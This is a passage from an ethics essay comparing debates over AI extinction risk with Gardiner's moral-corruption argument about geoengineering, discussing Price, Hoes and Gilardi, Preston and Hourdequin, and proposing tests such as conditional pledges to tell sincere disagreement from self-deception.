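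Price criticises a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial also suggested that such talk helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price considers this attack on scientists' motives reckless, and compares it with the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, which killed all seven astronauts aboard the space shuttle. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rocket's seals fail, and recommended delaying the launch. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and the engineers' managers overruled them.

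Price's principle can establish that a risk deserves investigation, but not how much money or time to spend on it. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war also meet its low threshold, so Jecker and colleagues' question about proportion is still unanswered. But the two sides disagree less than the accusations suggest, because Price also wants one community to deal with both near and distant risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence that such talk doesn't crowd out other concerns among the public. Because legislators' time and research money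 are scarcer than worry, it does not settle whether they move from one problem to the other.

### Whether accusations of corruption do harm

Accusations of bad faith may also discourage people whose work is useful. The philosopher Christopher Preston raised this objection about geoengineering. He accepts that moral corruption is a danger, but thinks people should believe scientists who say they do not want geoengineering to replace emissions cuts. Well-meaning researchers become defensive when someone suggests otherwise. Preston wants people to heed the warning about corruption without letting it drive the discussion.

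Gardiner replies that he is not accusing the researchers, and that their good intentions may make little difference to what governments do with their work. He had seen no evidence that his argument discouraged anyone from talking to ethicists. In his experience, many scientists already hesitate to study geoengineering because they fear others will misuse it, and open discussion of corruption puts that fear into words. He thinks it is more dangerous to encourage people by assuming that governments will consider only responsible versions of geoengineering.

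The same dispute could arise over safety researchers at AI companies. A method that detects deception in models is useful, even if the company also cites it to justify releasing a more dangerous model. Using Gardiner's distinction, a critic can welcome the research and reject the justification. But few people who hear the word "corruption" will take it as a comment on public discourse, so Preston's worry is reasonable even if Gardiner's definition is clear. Critics would do better to say exactly which option or evidence an argument leaves out.

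Some people delay because they are torn. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, calls this moral ambivalence. Parents who care about the climate may still drive their children to distant sports competitions, because both things matter to them. Such people often resolve the conflict by telling themselves that there is no alternative. Hourdequin notes that opponents of climate action use the same phrase insincerely, so listeners cannot infer the motive from the phrase alone. She also worries that Gardiner's pessimism could be self-fulfilling, since some of her students conclude from it that ethics has no place in climate policy.

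Many people in AI are plausibly ambivalent. An engineer may fear the technology and also hope it will cure her father's illness. A rule that made the decision for her would help her, whereas someone using safety as a cover would try to block it.

### Telling corruption from sincere disagreement

Two people can look at the same evidence about AI and honestly disagree about the danger, how much to value future people, or whether China would keep an agreement, so their conclusions alone don't show whether either is deceiving themselves. A better test is to ask them in advance what would change their minds, then see how they respond if it happens. If someone says that only a real incident would justify regulation, and after one occurs says it would take a larger one, their doubt was probably unreasonable. People who worry about extinction should face the same test and be able to name results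 that would reduce their worry.

A conditional pledge is a good test of the frontier argument. If a company says it would slow down if it weren't for its rivals, governments could ask it to sign a binding pledge that takes effect only when those rivals sign too, with inspectors to check compliance. Signing would do the company almost no harm if its rivals refused. It might still have honest objections to the inspectors or the details. But if it rejected every version and offered none of its own, it would be hard to believe that only its rivals were stopping it.
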